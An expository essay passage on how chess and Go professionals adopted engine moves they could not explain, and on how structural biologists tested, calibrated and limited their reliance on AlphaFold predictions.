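If tested results replaced reasons as the check, professionals should adopt a machine's outputs faster when the test evidence is stronger, and restrict their use when a test exposes a weakness. Adopting outputs on little evidence, or using them in the same way after a serious failure, would count against the reliabilists. A failure with no warning sign in the record, but which a person following the reasons would have caught, would also count against them. It would show that results were not a sufficient check, even if professionals had been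 right to think the machine was usually better.

The view that winning takes the place of checking would be weakened if professionals rejected a winning system because it had not passed an independent test, or delayed using it until they had run their own test. It would also be weakened if they kept checking individual outputs while rivals who didn't check were doing better.

Go allows a fairly clean comparison because AlphaGo's 4–1 and 60–0 records came less than a year apart. Professionals who copied its opening moves after the 4–1 match against Lee had little statistical evidence that it was stronger than he was. Those who waited for the 60–0 run had overwhelming evidence that it was stronger than they were, but still not much evidence about any single move.

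## How quickly chess and Go players adopted moves they could not explain

Neither chess nor Go has ever had a rule that players must justify their moves. An arbiter checks that a move is legal and that the player has time left. A move learned from a computer the night before counts as much as one the player found at the board. So when professionals began copying machines, they did not have to give up any formal requirement to justify their moves.

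Chess and Go players did have ways of explaining moves. Chess teachers condensed centuries of games into maxims such as "a knight on the rim is dim", and Go teachers had their own. DeepMind's *Innovations of AlphaGo* recalls a saying that building along the fourth line from the edge brings influence, the third line territory and the second "only defeat". After a chess game, opponents normally held a post-mortem, in which they told each other what they had been thinking. In *Hand versus chip*, the grandmaster Speelman (2025) writes that engines have partly replaced this conversation, though he still recommends it.

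Prominent people in both games still defend the habit of looking for the reasons behind a move. Lee Chang-ho, a former Go world champion, told players to work out why the machine chose a move and make it their own rather than simply follow it, according to Segye Ilbo's *‘인간은 끝났다’던 알파고 쇼크…이세돌 이후 10년, 신진서 290수가 쓴 ‘인간의 반격’* (2026). In chess, Defector's *Javokhir Sindarov Is Putting The Pressure On Gukesh Dommaraju* (2026) counts understanding why prepared moves are supposed to be good among the skills of a title match. These statements show what players think they ought to do, but a player can stop looking for reasons in private without anyone at the board noticing.

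### Chess: from checking ideas to supplying them

Computers entered chess preparation in stages. Kasparov had a database in 1987, and by the early 2000s, according to Polgár, a professional could no longer do without an engine. In those years players usually started with their own idea and used the engine to look for flaws in it.

Later, the ideas increasingly came from engines. In Wilkenfeld's article in The New Atlantis, Dirk Jan ten Geuzendam, editor of the magazine New in Chess, recalls that programmers first tried to imitate human play, but that humans were eventually "trying to follow the thought process of the computers". Maxime Vachier-Lagrave, a French grandmaster then ranked sixth in the world, told Wilkenfeld that players now consider moves that look far-fetched because they can quickly check with an engine whether a move that breaks the old principles pays off many moves later.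 Players could often partly verify such a move by replaying the engine's line until they saw the gain themselves.

Chess players who judged moves by results alone had reason to copy engines long before AlphaZero, because Stockfish was already far stronger than any human. AlphaZero's wins over Stockfish gave them little further reason. In 2017 it won 28 of 100 games against Stockfish and drew the rest. In a rematch of 1,000 games it won 155, lost 6 and drew the rest. Counting a draw as half a point, it scored 64 per cent in the first match and about 57 per cent in the second, which correspond to leads of roughly 100 and 50 Elo points.

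AlphaZero's style of play came as a shock, and Hassabis, whose company DeepMind built the program, called it "almost alien". He said he learned from its games that a player could sacrifice pieces for a long-term positional advantage as well as a short-term tactical one. A grandmaster can check a tactical sacrifice by calculating until the material comes back, but a positional sacrifice may never win it back, so the player has to trust the evaluation of the final position. Hassabis admitted that even DeepMind didn't know how the program valued a rook against a knight.

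Players soon had this kind of evaluation on their own computers. Leela Chess Zero, a free program modelled on AlphaZero, was playing in engine tournaments by 2018, and Stockfish added a neural network in 2020. The screen looked much the same as before, so a player could switch from a readable formula to an unreadable one by installing an update.

The German grandmaster Jan Gustafsson calls uncritical use of an engine "hitting spacebar", after the key that plays its first choice, TechSpot reports. Players who prepare this way look strong while the opponent stays within their prepared lines, but may lose without understanding why once the opponent leaves them. Vachier-Lagrave warns that if players make a habit of following engine lines, their brain "will not switch on" in a real game.

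During games, players still turn down moves they can't justify. In Romania in May 2025, the world champion, Gukesh Dommaraju, considered a queen move against Praggnanandhaa Rameshbabu that engines rated best. He exchanged queens instead, and later lost his advantage and drew. He told reporters that he had seen the queen move but "did not see a follow up", according to Hindustan Times' *Gukesh-Pragg battle to a draw at Superbet*. If the move had been in his prepared analysis, he could have played it at once. So the same player may want reasons for a move he finds himself but rely on results for one he has memorized.

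### A remembered move in the wrong position

Nepomniachtchi lost a game to Caruana in 2024 with a nearly instant pawn move, which shows what a player doesn't learn by memorizing a move. *Too much and not enough* (McShane, 2024) gives the moves. Nepomniachtchi, playing White, had his king on b1, next to a pawn on a2. Caruana's queen on a6 and bishop on e6 were both aimed at that pawn, but his own rook on c4 and a white knight on b3 blocked the bishop.

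On move 18 Nepomniachtchi pushed a pawn from g4 to g5, attacking the black knight on f6. White often wants this push, because the knight helps to guard Black's king and the attack usually forces it to move. Here the knight could take a pawn on e4, and White had no good way to take it back:

- If White captures with the knight from c3, Black's rook takes the bishop on d4. When the knight on b3 takes the rook, nothing blocks the black bishop any longer. The queen captures on a2 with check and gives mate on a1 a move later.
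- If White captures with the f-pawn, as Nepomniachtchi did, Black exchanges bishops on d4, which draws the knight away from b3. Black's rook then takes the knight on c3. White can't take the rook, because the queen again captures on a2 and mate follows.

Nepomniachtchi resigned after Caruana's 25th move. His push on g5 was bad because of where four or five other pieces stood, and it might have been good with one of them on a different square. This fits McShane's guess that Nepomniachtchi was recalling a similar position, so the mistake doesn't imply that his engine was wrong. McShane argues that half-remembering a variation is more dangerous than not knowing it, and that players have to understand each move and rehearse it often. He adds that understanding one position saves little work on the next, because positions that look alike can call for different moves.

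### Escaping the opponent's preparation

When both players have studied the same engine's moves, neither gains much advantage from them. Carlsen and Caruana drew all 12 classical games of their 2018 title match, and many took this as a sign that engine preparation was killing slow chess. The long-term evidence is less clear. Wilkenfeld cites an analysis which found that draws had become up to three times as frequent since 1850 but had declined slightly since about 1990, as engines improved. Stronger play probably accounts for much of the earlier rise.

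Some players have responded by playing faster games. After a tiring title defence in 2021, which included an eight-hour game, Carlsen declined to defend the title again and concentrated on rapid and blitz chess. According to TechSpot, players make more mistakes in these games, so preparation counts for less. But a player who has memorised the first 15 moves also saves a larger share of the clock in a short game, so faster play may reduce the value of preparation less than it seems to.

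Carlsen has also promoted freestyle chess, a version of a variant that Bobby Fischer created, in which the starting position varies among 960 possibilities from game to game. Engines evaluate these positions as readily as the usual one, but nobody can memorize openings for all of them. Players therefore have to find moves from the start, though they still don't have to explain them.

The third response is to choose a move that the engine ranks lower, as Praggnanandhaa did in the Ruy Lopez. Peter Doggers, author of *The Chess Revolution*, told Bloomberg that players had given up on getting a clear advantage from the opening and were "going for surprises" instead. At the 2024 Candidates, Hikaru Nakamura chose a theoretically weaker and little-studied branch of a mainstream opening, but only drew. Speelman describes players searching further down the engine's list for moves an opponent could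 plausibly have overlooked. The opponent then has to work everything out alone, while the player who chose the move knows the engine's evaluation and ideas from related lines.

The 2026 title match in Geneva included both memorization and surprise. Hindustan Times' *World Chess Championship* (2026) reports that the challenger, Javokhir Sindarov, spent six minutes on his first 13 moves in the first game. He was following Caruana's 2020 win against Wesley So until move 13, according to The Asian Age's *World Chess Championship 2026* (2026). Gukesh spent 36 minutes on one of his replies. Sindarov had to think in the third game, when Gukesh chose a fifth move and a continuation that players had used mostly in the 1980s and 1990s. Asianet Newsable's *World Chess Championship Game 3 Ends In Draw After Gukesh Surprises* (2026) quotes Sindarov as saying afterwards that his team had checked the move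 "but not that deep".

Both games ended in draws. After 7 of the 14 games, Sindarov led by two wins to none. Defector attributes the first win to Gukesh miscalculating in an endgame, long after both players' preparation had ended.

### Move 37 and its first imitators

Go players had no such gradual introduction, because before AlphaGo no program was strong enough for professionals to learn from. In March 2016, in its second game against Lee Sedol, AlphaGo played move 37 on the fifth line from the edge, diagonally from a white stone on the fourth. By the usual principles this gave White too much territory along the side. Commentators at first thought the move was a mistake, but AlphaGo went on to win the game.

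DeepMind's estimate that a human would have chosen the move about one time in ten thousand measures how unusual it was, not its quality. In AlphaGo's search formula, a move with a probability of 0.0001 starts with an exploration bonus one thousandth that of a move with a probability of 0.1. The program would therefore rarely try such a move unless it kept judging the resulting positions to be good. This explains how AlphaGo could find a move that people overlook, but spectators in 2016 could not see the search that led to it.

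Hassabis treats move 37 as the moment that showed AI was ready for scientific problems. The move was much less useful to players preparing for a tournament, because it suited a whole-board position that will almost certainly never occur again. Professionals copied sequences they could use in any game, especially in the corners.

DeepMind described two of these in spring 2017. One was an early invasion of the corner at the 3-3 point, three lines from each edge. The textbook version secures the corner but gives the opponent a strong outward-facing wall, so teachers had long considered it unsuitable for the opening. AlphaGo left out the last few exchanges, which made the corner slightly less safe but also made the wall weaker. At least one professional had already tried this in an official game. The other was a new variation of a famously complicated pattern called the Magic Sword. The Korean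 professional Kim Jiseok used this variation in a tournament game and won.

DeepMind published reasons for both sequences, but AlphaGo had supplied only the moves, and people had worked out the reasons by studying the finished games. Professionals were adopting these moves within weeks or months, before most of them had a program of similar strength to test what happened if an opponent replied differently.

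### What nearly 70,000 games show

In *The dual edges of AI*, Choi, Kang and colleagues (2025) measured how far this spread, using 69,996 professional games from 2003 to 2021 with about 15 million moves by 1,714 players. They recorded the first eight moves in the first corner where the players fought, with the players alternating, and treated each distinct sequence as a standard pattern. A pattern's yearly share is the number of times it appeared divided by the number of all patterns recorded that year.

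The study compares play before and after February 2017, when Leela, the first public Go engine of the new kind, came out. AlphaGo had beaten Lee almost a year earlier, but professionals could not run it themselves. The most common pattern after Leela's release had risen from a share of about 0 per cent to 18.7 per cent shortly afterwards. Four of the five leading patterns in the later period had been rare before the release, and the five that had dominated quickly fell out of use.

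Choi and colleagues used two measures of variety. The first is the combined share of the four most common patterns, which had stayed between 8 and 13 per cent for about 15 years. It rose to 37 per cent. The second is the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, which economists use to measure how far a few firms dominate a market. It adds up the squares of all the shares:

HHI = *s*₁² + *s*₂² + … + *s*ₙ²

If *n* patterns are equally common, the index is 1/*n*. Its rise from about 0.005 to about 0.05 is therefore equivalent to going from 200 equally common patterns to 20. Because the index squares each pattern's share, the largest shares get most of the weight. A pattern with a share of 18.7 per cent adds 0.035 by itself, so much of the increase may reflect a single pattern.

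These figures probably understate how many professionals had adopted the new patterns, because a pattern appears in the data only if both players follow it for all eight moves. If 60 per cent of professionals would play a sequence from either side and opponents met at random, it would appear in only 36 per cent of the games in which someone could start it.

The strongest players changed the most. Choi and colleagues compared the top and bottom tenths of players in the yearly rankings. Ten patterns made up 4.02 per cent of those that the top group started in 2003 and 66.8 per cent in 2021. For the bottom group, the share rose from 2.48 to 52.6 per cent. Choi and colleagues suggest that top players understand the engine's recommendations better and can work out how to continue. They add that the best players had no stronger players to learn from until the machines arrived.

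Other explanations fit the same figures. Top players have more to gain from a small advantage in the opening, and probably spend more time preparing. They also meet opponents who are quick to punish an outdated pattern. These explanations don't require top players to understand the new patterns better. The gap between the groups is also much smaller than the change in both.

The study has no comparison group, because every professional could use the new engines from about the same time. Choi and colleagues could only compare the years before February 2017 with the years after, so their result may include the effects of anything else that changed professional Go around then. They answer that players' use of patterns had been remarkably stable until then, despite earlier software and the emergence of star players. It is also hard to think of another cause that would have introduced sequences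 that engines favoured and almost nobody had played before. The attribution to engines is therefore fairly safe, though the exact size of the effect is less certain. The claim that the new patterns are better balanced is less independent of the engines, because Choi and colleagues judge balance by the moves' winning probabilities, which an engine has to calculate.

### What the players were waiting for

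The dates partly indicate whether professionals waited for evidence. AlphaGo's 4–1 win in March 2016 was weak statistical evidence that it was stronger than Lee. A reader of *How Go Players Disempower Themselves to AI*, the Go teacher's essay about cheating students, points out that Lee ranked only fourth in the world at the start of that year. The concentration figures show no jump in 2016, but they do show one after the 60–0 run at New Year 2017, which was overwhelming evidence. Later that year AlphaGo also beat Ke Jie, then the top-ranked player, and its successor AlphaGo Zero won 100–0 against the version that had played Lee.

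This is the pattern one would expect if professionals wanted a convincing record before adopting the moves. But the public engine came out only weeks after the 60–0 run, and until then players had few machine games to copy and no way to check their own moves with such an engine. The yearly data can't show whether better evidence or better access led players to adopt the moves. In either case, the corner sequences they adopted had no long record in games between people.

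### The view from Seoul in 2026

Ten years after the match with Lee, Michelle Kim visited the Korea Baduk Association in Seoul, which governs professional Go in South Korea, for MIT Technology Review. In *AI Is Rewiring How the World's Best Go Players Think* (February 2026), she reported that players were training to reproduce the machine's moves as closely as they could, "even when the machine's thinking remains mysterious to them". *A decade after AlphaGo AI trained Go players are all thinking alike* (Griffin, 2026) includes the same interviews at length.

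Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, starts each morning with KataGo, the open-source engine that most South Korean professionals use. When it marks its preferred move with a blue spot, Shin rearranges the stones to try to understand why the program chose it, a question he says he thinks about constantly. Kim Chae-young, one of the leading women, had to abandon much of what her father, also a professional, had taught her, because the intuition she had built up "turned out to be wrong". Her screen shows winning probabilities but no explanations, and she describes learning from it as developing a gut feeling more than reasoning through each move. Nam Chi-hyung, a professor of Go at Myongji University, says that top players can imitate the machine's moves but have not yet deduced general principles behind them.

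Many players told MIT Technology Review that the first 50 moves of a game are often identical to the engine's suggestions. The article cites a 2022 study which found that Shin's moves matched the engine's choice 37.5 per cent of the time, against an average of 28.5 per cent for all players in the study. A 2023 study it cites found that top players matched the engine over a third of the time. To tell how much of this is copying, one would also need to know how often professionals' moves matched the engine's choices before they had access to one. Many moves in Go are nearly forced, such as saving a group that is about to be captured, and a strong player from 1990 would have agreed with KataGo on those.

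Players disagree about what the game has lost. Lee Sedol, who retired three years after losing to AlphaGo, says that he learned Go as an art, and that copying moves "from an answer key" is no longer art. In 2021 Ke Jie called it tiring and painful to watch the same openings again and again. But Lee was much warmer in *8 years later* (2024), a piece for Google's company blog, where he wrote that students can learn far more by studying games played by AI. Engines have also made good training available to more people. For decades, players improved by studying with top male professionals, in circles that women found hard to enter. In 2022 Choi Jeong became the first woman to reach the final of a major international tournament. Kim Chae-young says that seeing leading men's mistakes on her screen "broke the psychological barrier".

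Shin disputes the idea that imitation wins games. In *AI·인간의 미래, ‘공존’에 달렸다… 맞설 수 없다면 ‘동행’이 답이다* (2026), an August interview with Seoul Shinmun, he says that the top players have memorized most of the blue spots, so the players who succeed are those who best make the moves their own. He also says that anyone who stands still falls behind, because everyone is getting closer to playing like the machine. This is the competitive pressure that the first of the three views describes. Players now also use engines to study one another's games, and Shin prepares partly to avoid being predictable.

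### How the two games compare

Go players seem to have adopted engine moves faster than chess players did, but the size of the gap depends on the starting point. Deep Blue beat Kasparov in 1997, and by Polgár's account a chess professional needed an engine within a few years. AlphaGo beat Lee in 2016, and Go openings had changed visibly within a year or two. The gap is only a few years if counted from these matches, but far larger if counted from the first useful software. Chess players had worked with databases and weak engines since the late 1980s and could compare the engines' evaluations with their own as the software improved, whereas Go players started with a program that was already stronger than they were.

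The evidence also differs between the two games. Go has yearly shares of recorded sequences, while the dates for chess come mostly from players' memories. Players may well remember when engines became indispensable but not when they first played a move they couldn't explain.

Chess and Go differ more in the outcome of adoption than in its speed. Go openings converged on a few patterns, while many chess players look for ways around the engine's first choice. In a thread that Matovic (2026) opened about the MIT Technology Review article on the chess-programming forum TalkChess, one contributor guessed that chess may have many equally good moves, whereas accurate opening play may matter more in Go. If so, a chess player can surprise an opponent with almost no harm to their own position, while a Go player who leaves the main pattern ends up in a worse one. This is only a guess, but it agrees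 with Doggers's remark that chess engines rate the surprising moves as equal.

In Go, a surprising move can be worth losing a few points, as Shin found when he played KataGo in July 2026 with a two-stone head start, worth about 18 points. KataGo's second move in the first game was one that people rarely play. Shin thought it might have lost the program about a point, but Son's *World No. 1 Go player Shin Jin-seo falls to KataGo* quotes him as saying that it "made all of my preparation over the past month useless". He resigned after 245 moves. In the second game, two days later, the players entered a long corner pattern that professionals have studied since AlphaGo. International Business Times' *Go World No. 1 Shin Jin-seo Shocks AI KataGo With 4.5-Point Win* reports that they played 53 moves in about five minutes, which settled a quarter of the board. Korea JoongAng Daily's *‘Shin-telligence’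 beats an actual AI in two-stone handicap Go match* reports that Shin made no mistakes in the pattern. He won that game by 4.5 points and then won the third.

### What shares of moves cannot show about understanding

The records of those games show that Shin knew the long pattern perfectly, but not whether he understood the reason for each move or had memorized the order. Choi and colleagues' data also don't distinguish a player who can refute every alternative to the eighth move from one who has memorized the eight moves. A pattern's rising share is therefore good evidence that players trust it, but no evidence of why they do.

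Choi and colleagues also found that after the engines arrived, professionals spent less time on the standard patterns and more on the later parts of the game, which they can't prepare. This doesn't show whether they understood the patterns, because players reciting a pattern from memory would also play it quickly. Scientific American has reported that *AI’s Victories in Go Inspire Better Human Game Playing*, but better moves could likewise come from memory or from insight. To tell the two apart, one has to look at what players do when an opponent leaves the pattern or when the pattern runs out.

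## What structural biologists required before relying on AlphaFold

Structural biologists test prediction programs in CASP, the Critical Assessment of protein Structure Prediction, which they set up in 1994 and have held every two years since. By the time AlphaFold succeeded in 2020, they had long agreed on how to score a prediction and on roughly what score would count as matching an experiment. By contrast, nobody had designed AlphaGo's matches to test the opening moves that Go professionals later copied.

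### A contest with unpublished answers

In CASP, laboratories that have recently determined a protein's shape, or are about to, let the organisers pass its amino-acid sequence to the contestants before the structure is published. According to *Protein structure prediction by AlphaFold2*, an article on the program's design, contestants have three weeks to return their predictions. The organisers then compare these with the experimental structure. The assessors don't know whose predictions they are scoring. The organisers choose proteins that will strain current programs, so the targets are harder than average.

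The main score is the GDT_TS, the "global distance test total score". The assessors lay the prediction over the experimental structure and look at one particular carbon atom, the Cα, in each amino acid. As *Implications of AlphaFold2 for crystallographic phasing by molecular replacement* explains, they find the percentage of these atoms that lie within 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms of their true positions and take the average:

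GDT_TS = (*P*₁ + *P*₂ + *P*₄ + *P*₈) / 4

An ångström (Å) is a ten-billionth of a metre, and a carbon atom is about 1.4 Å wide. A prediction with 70 per cent of its atoms within 1 Å, 88 per cent within 2 Å, 95 per cent within 4 Å and 99 per cent within 8 Å scores 88, the average of the four percentages. An atom 9 Å from its true position lowers the score as much as one 50 Å away, so a prediction can score well even if a small part of it is completely wrong.

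CASP's assessors had long treated a score of 90 as equivalent to experimental accuracy. Hill and Stein (2026) report in an economics working paper, *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science*, that winning teams rarely averaged above 40 until 2016. DeepMind's first AlphaFold averaged nearly 60 in 2018, and AlphaFold2, a completely redesigned program, averaged nearly 90 in 2020. Biologists now usually mean AlphaFold2 when they say AlphaFold.

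The typical error shows the same jump. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021), DeepMind's own account, gives a median backbone error of 0.96 Å over 87 protein domains (parts of a protein that each fold into a compact unit), against 2.8 Å for the next best team. The 95 per cent confidence intervals, 0.85 to 1.16 Å and 2.7 to 4.0 Å, are far apart.

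When contestants in CASP fail to predict how a protein's domains sit relative to each other, the assessors score the domains separately, so a program could get a high score with two well-shaped halves joined at the wrong angle. In *AlphaFold and the future of structural biology* (2023), an editorial in three crystallography journals, Read, Baker and colleagues note that many AlphaFold models had large errors of this kind, including some of those submitted to CASP in 2020.

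The CASP assessors scored the predicted coordinates and did not require DeepMind to explain how the network produced them. John Moult, who founded CASP, said that the protein folding problem was "in some sense" solved.

The first AlphaFold clearly outperformed competing programs in 2018, but Hill and Stein write that people did not consider it good enough to replace experiments. AlphaFold2 came close to matching experimental measurements, which remained the standard for judging it, but did not surpass them. Chess engines, by contrast, beat the players who then began to copy them.

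### Release and uptake

DeepMind announced the CASP result in November 2020, published its paper on 15 July 2021 and released the code the same month. In the paper, DeepMind also tested AlphaFold on 3,144 protein chains whose structures were newer than any in the training data. The median error was 1.46 Å, larger than at CASP partly because this test covered whole chains, including the relative positions of their domains.

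A week after the paper came out, DeepMind and the European Bioinformatics Institute (EMBL-EBI) opened a free database of predictions. It began with about 365,000 predictions, including nearly all human proteins, and passed 200 million in July 2022. In March 2026 it gained 1.7 million predicted complexes, in which proteins bind to each other. Labcompare's *1.7 Million Protein Complexes Added to AlphaFold Database* reports 3.4 million users in 190 countries. *AlphaFold Protein Structure Database 2025*, by Bertoni, Tsenkov and colleagues (2025), who run the database, reports that 4.5 million people have ever visited its website. Neither figure shows how many people relied on the predictions.

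Citations in experimental work are a better guide to reliance. Laboratories deposit the structures they determine in the Protein Data Bank (PDB), a public archive. In *AlphaFold two years on*, a review from DeepMind, Kovalevskiy, Mateos-Garcia and Tunyasuvunakool (2024) found about 850 deposits up to January 2023 whose papers used AlphaFold. In *AI predictions and the expansion of scientific frontiers*, Sun, Choi and Yin (2026) found that papers citing AlphaFold accounted for 20.5 per cent of new structures by 2024, though a citation doesn't always mean use. They also found that growth had already begun to level off.

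The evidence for AlphaFold came about eight months before its code and database, whereas in Go the convincing record and the first public engine arrived almost together. Experimenters took up AlphaFold within months of its release, so they probably delayed more for lack of access than out of doubt.

### How to read the confidence scores

AlphaFold gives two estimates of its own error. One, the pLDDT, scores each amino acid from 0 to 100. It predicts another score, the lDDT, which measures how well a structural model reproduces the distances between an amino acid and its neighbours within about 15 Å. The lDDT is close to 100 if nearly all those distances are right to within a fraction of an ångström.

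Users usually treat a pLDDT above 90 as very high confidence, 70 to 90 as confident, 50 to 70 as low and below 50 as very low. A score below 50 often means that the region is disordered, with no fixed shape to predict.

The predicted aligned error (PAE) for amino acids *x* and *y* is the distance by which *y* is predicted to be out of place when the predicted and true structures are aligned at *x*. The database shows these values as a square plot with a cell for every pair. Values of a few ångströms indicate confidence in how the two parts are positioned relative to each other, and values above about 15 or 20 Å indicate very little confidence.

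The following protein is invented, but it has a common layout. It has 420 amino acids:

- Amino acids 1 to 150 form one domain, with a pLDDT of about 94 and PAE values of 2 to 4 Å among themselves.
- Amino acids 171 to 340 form another domain, with a pLDDT of about 91 and similarly low PAE values among themselves. A short linker joins it to the first domain.
- Between the two domains the PAE is about 22 Å.
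- Amino acids 341 to 420 form a tail with a pLDDT of about 35.

A biologist can reasonably use the shape of either domain, for example to decide where to cut the protein so that one domain can be grown by itself. The model may also show a groove where the domains meet, but the PAE of 22 Å means that the groove may not exist. The pLDDT does not reveal this, because most neighbours of an amino acid are in its own domain and stay the same distance from it if the whole domain rotates. Yet a rotation of 30 degrees moves an atom 40 Å from the hinge by 2 × 40 × sin 15°, or about 21 Å. The tail appears as a long loop around the rest of the protein, but its path is meaningless because the viewer has to draw it somewhere.

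### What calibration means

A weather forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on about 70 per cent of the days for which she gives a 70 per cent chance of rain. Similarly, the pLDDT is calibrated if predictions with a pLDDT of 90 turn out to have an actual lDDT of about 90 on average. Jumper and colleagues checked this on 10,795 protein chains and fitted the line

lDDT = 0.997 × pLDDT − 1.17

By this formula, a pLDDT of 90 corresponds to an actual score of 88.6 and a pLDDT of 70 to one of 68.6, so pLDDT overstates accuracy by about 1.4 points on average. The correlation between the two scores was 0.76, which means that pLDDT accounts for a little over half of the variation in accuracy (0.76² ≈ 0.58). Any one prediction can therefore be noticeably better or worse than its pLDDT.

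A calibrated confidence score is more useful than a single overall accuracy record because it gives an expected error for each part of a prediction, so users can decide which parts to doubt. But the calibration is based on earlier predictions, all of them for proteins whose structures experimenters had determined. Proteins that no experimental method can resolve may differ from these, and there is no direct way to check whether the score is calibrated for them.

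### Comparing predictions with the raw data

A structure in the PDB is partly an interpretation. X-ray crystallography produces a map of electron density, and a crystallographer builds a model of the atoms to fit it. Some scientists therefore suggested that AlphaFold might be right where it disagreed with a deposited model.

In *AlphaFold predictions are valuable hypotheses and accelerate but do not replace experimental structure determination* (Nature Methods, 2023), Terwilliger, Liebschner and colleagues compared AlphaFold's predictions and the deposited models with 102 high-quality maps. They calculated the maps from crystallographic data without using the deposited models. Their procedure started from AlphaFold's predictions, so any bias in the maps should have favoured AlphaFold. The deposited models had an average correlation of 0.86 with their maps, where 1 is perfect, while the predictions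 averaged 0.56. Bending the predictions to correct their overall distortion raised their average only to 0.67.

Proteins are flexible, so some disagreement between structures is not an error. To allow for this, the team also compared 926 pairs of experimental structures of the same protein in different crystal forms. The differences within those pairs are a fair estimate of how much a protein's structure varies between experiments. The table compares them with AlphaFold's errors in Cα atom positions.

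| Case | Median difference | Differing by more than 2 Å |
|---|---|---|
| pLDDT above 90 | 0.6 Å | 10% |
| pLDDT 80–90 | 1.1 Å | 22% |
| pLDDT 70–80 | 1.5 Å | 33% |
| pLDDT below 70 | 3.5 Å | 77% |
| Same protein, two crystal forms | 0.3 Å | 5% |

Even where AlphaFold was most confident, its typical error was about twice the natural variation, and one atom in ten was more than 2 Å out of place. In one protein, six consecutive amino acids in a very-high-confidence region did not fit the experimental density, while the deposited model fitted it closely. If such errors fell at random, only 35 per cent of binding sites lined with ten very-high-confidence amino acids would be free of them (0.9¹⁰). The errors cluster, so the true share is higher, but nobody can tell from the confidence score which sites are free of errors.

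Side chains, the parts of amino acids that stick out from the backbone and do much of the chemistry, were less reliable too. Of the side chains with a pLDDT of at least 70, 20 per cent differed clearly from the deposited model and 7 per cent were incompatible with the data. For the pairs of crystal forms, the figures were 6 and 2 per cent. The original papers on the 102 proteins singled out 733 amino acids for discussion, and 7 per cent of those were also incompatible with the data, so AlphaFold did no better on the parts that biologists cared about most.

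The sample probably overstates AlphaFold's accuracy. AlphaFold had a pLDDT above 90 for 86 per cent of the amino acids in these proteins, but for only 36 per cent of those in the full set of human proteins. However, the error rates were consistent with DeepMind's published estimates, so users who had read those had been warned.

Terwilliger and colleagues recommend treating predictions as "exceptionally useful hypotheses" and confirming structural details by experiment. How much confirmation a user needs depends on the question. An error of 1 Å hardly matters to someone comparing distant evolutionary relatives whose structures differ by 2 or 3 Å. But Paul Adams, a team member, says in Berkeley Lab's *When is AI alone adequate for answering scientific questions?* that there is "no substitute for experimental data" for seeing how a drug molecule fits into a protein.

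### Ligands, alternative shapes and disorder

Some errors arise because AlphaFold2's input includes no information about ligands, the smaller molecules and ions that bind to a protein and often change its shape. For one CASP target, the program still placed the side chains around a zinc ion accurately without representing the ion, presumably because many proteins in its training data held zinc in the same way. But its prediction may differ from the shape a protein takes when it closes around a drug, and Read and colleagues cite work showing that the docking programs drug designers use work less well on predicted structures than on experimental ones.

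AlphaFold2 also produces one structure at a time, although many proteins switch between several. Read and colleagues explain that the program learns patterns and has almost no information about physics and chemistry, so it can't show how acidity, temperature or a binding partner shifts the balance between shapes. Changing one amino acid leaves the pattern, and therefore the prediction, much the same, even if the change would make the real protein fall apart. In one of Terwilliger and colleagues' cases, two copies of a protein exchange domains, but AlphaFold folded the single chain into a compact shape.

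AlphaFold 3, which DeepMind and its sister company Isomorphic Labs introduced in May 2024, removed an earlier limitation by accepting ligands, DNA and RNA as well as proteins, but it also has new limitations. It generates coordinates differently from earlier versions, and its developers warned that it sometimes predicts ordered structure in regions that are actually disordered, though usually with low confidence.

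In 2025 Matthew Masters, Amr Mahmoud and Markus Lill tested whether AlphaFold 3 and similar programs had learned why a ligand binds. They took an enzyme that binds ATP, the cell's fuel molecule, and replaced the amino acids lining the binding site with glycine, which has almost no side chain. Although this removed most of the contacts that hold ATP in place, the programs still put it in the same site. A test on known complexes would not have revealed this, because real proteins with a familiar binding pattern usually also have the chemistry that makes the ligand bind.

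### What the archive and the journals decided

Since 2006, years before AlphaFold appeared, the Protein Data Bank (PDB) has accepted only structures that rest substantially on experimental measurements. Journals have required authors to deposit experimental structures since the 1990s. Purely computed models are kept elsewhere, and AlphaFold's predictions have their own database. The American branch of the PDB has let visitors search these predictions alongside experimental structures since 2022, but labels them as computed. The archive itself thus requires structures to be checkable, and it does not admit predictions, however high their accuracy scores.

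Read and colleagues say their journals welcome papers about prediction methods and their use. They note that crystallographers now routinely start from predicted models, so a paper reporting a structure solved this way must add something to biological understanding. Prediction has made solving a structure less of an achievement, but authors still have to show their data.

Access to code caused a sharper dispute. In May 2024 Nature published the AlphaFold 3 paper without the code, although the journal normally expects authors to make code available. DeepMind supplied a written description of the algorithm and a free web server for non-commercial use, with a daily limit and a short list of permitted ligands. Hundreds of scientists endorsed an open letter of protest. Roland Dunbrack, who co-wrote the letter, had reviewed the paper and repeatedly asked for the code without receiving it.

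The critics wanted to be able to test the program, not to have individual predictions explained. The server gave them a structure for a single protein, but they couldn't run thousands of cases or try new drug-like molecules, so they had to take DeepMind's accuracy figures largely on trust. Even people who are willing to rely on a method because of its track record need someone to be able to test it. Nature's editors defended their decision to publish without the code. DeepMind promised to release the code within six months and did so in November 2024, with the trained network available to academics on request. By the end of that year, several other groups had built and released similar programs.

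The same question has returned with commercial systems. In *AlphaFold*, an anniversary article, Hassabis, Jumper and colleagues (2025) say that Isomorphic Labs has since developed a "unified drug design engine". The company has not released it for others to run, so outsiders depend on the results it chooses to report. A drug firm can still measure whether a particular molecule binds, but it can't learn the system's general error rate from an independent contest unless Isomorphic enters one.

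### Did laboratories stop measuring?

Determining a single structure by experiment can take months or years and cost $100,000 or more, so laboratories had a strong reason to stop doing it. Hill and Stein examined 61,638 structures deposited between 2017 and early 2024 and found no noticeable decline after July 2021. The number of papers reporting such experiments also held steady, including in leading journals. Hill and Stein warn that this may partly reflect habit, since established scientists may prefer the work they were trained for, and that better programs could still replace experiments.

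Predictions have made some experiments easier. An X-ray experiment records how strongly a crystal scatters the beam in each direction but not the phases, the relative timing of the waves, which are also needed to calculate a map. Crystallographers often take approximate phases from a similar solved structure, a method called molecular replacement. An AlphaFold prediction can now be used instead, and Kovalevskiy and colleagues describe cases where this worked after every model from the PDB had failed. The crystallographer then rebuilds the predicted model to fit the measured data.

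This gives the prediction a demanding test, though borrowed phases can bias the map towards the model they came from. Crystallographers guard against that by holding back a small share of the measurements and checking the finished model against them, which gives an error figure called R-free. Sun and colleagues found that structures from papers citing AlphaFold had worse R-free values on average, but the difference disappeared among structures with data of equal resolution. Scientists seem to have used AlphaFold on harder cases without lowering their standards.

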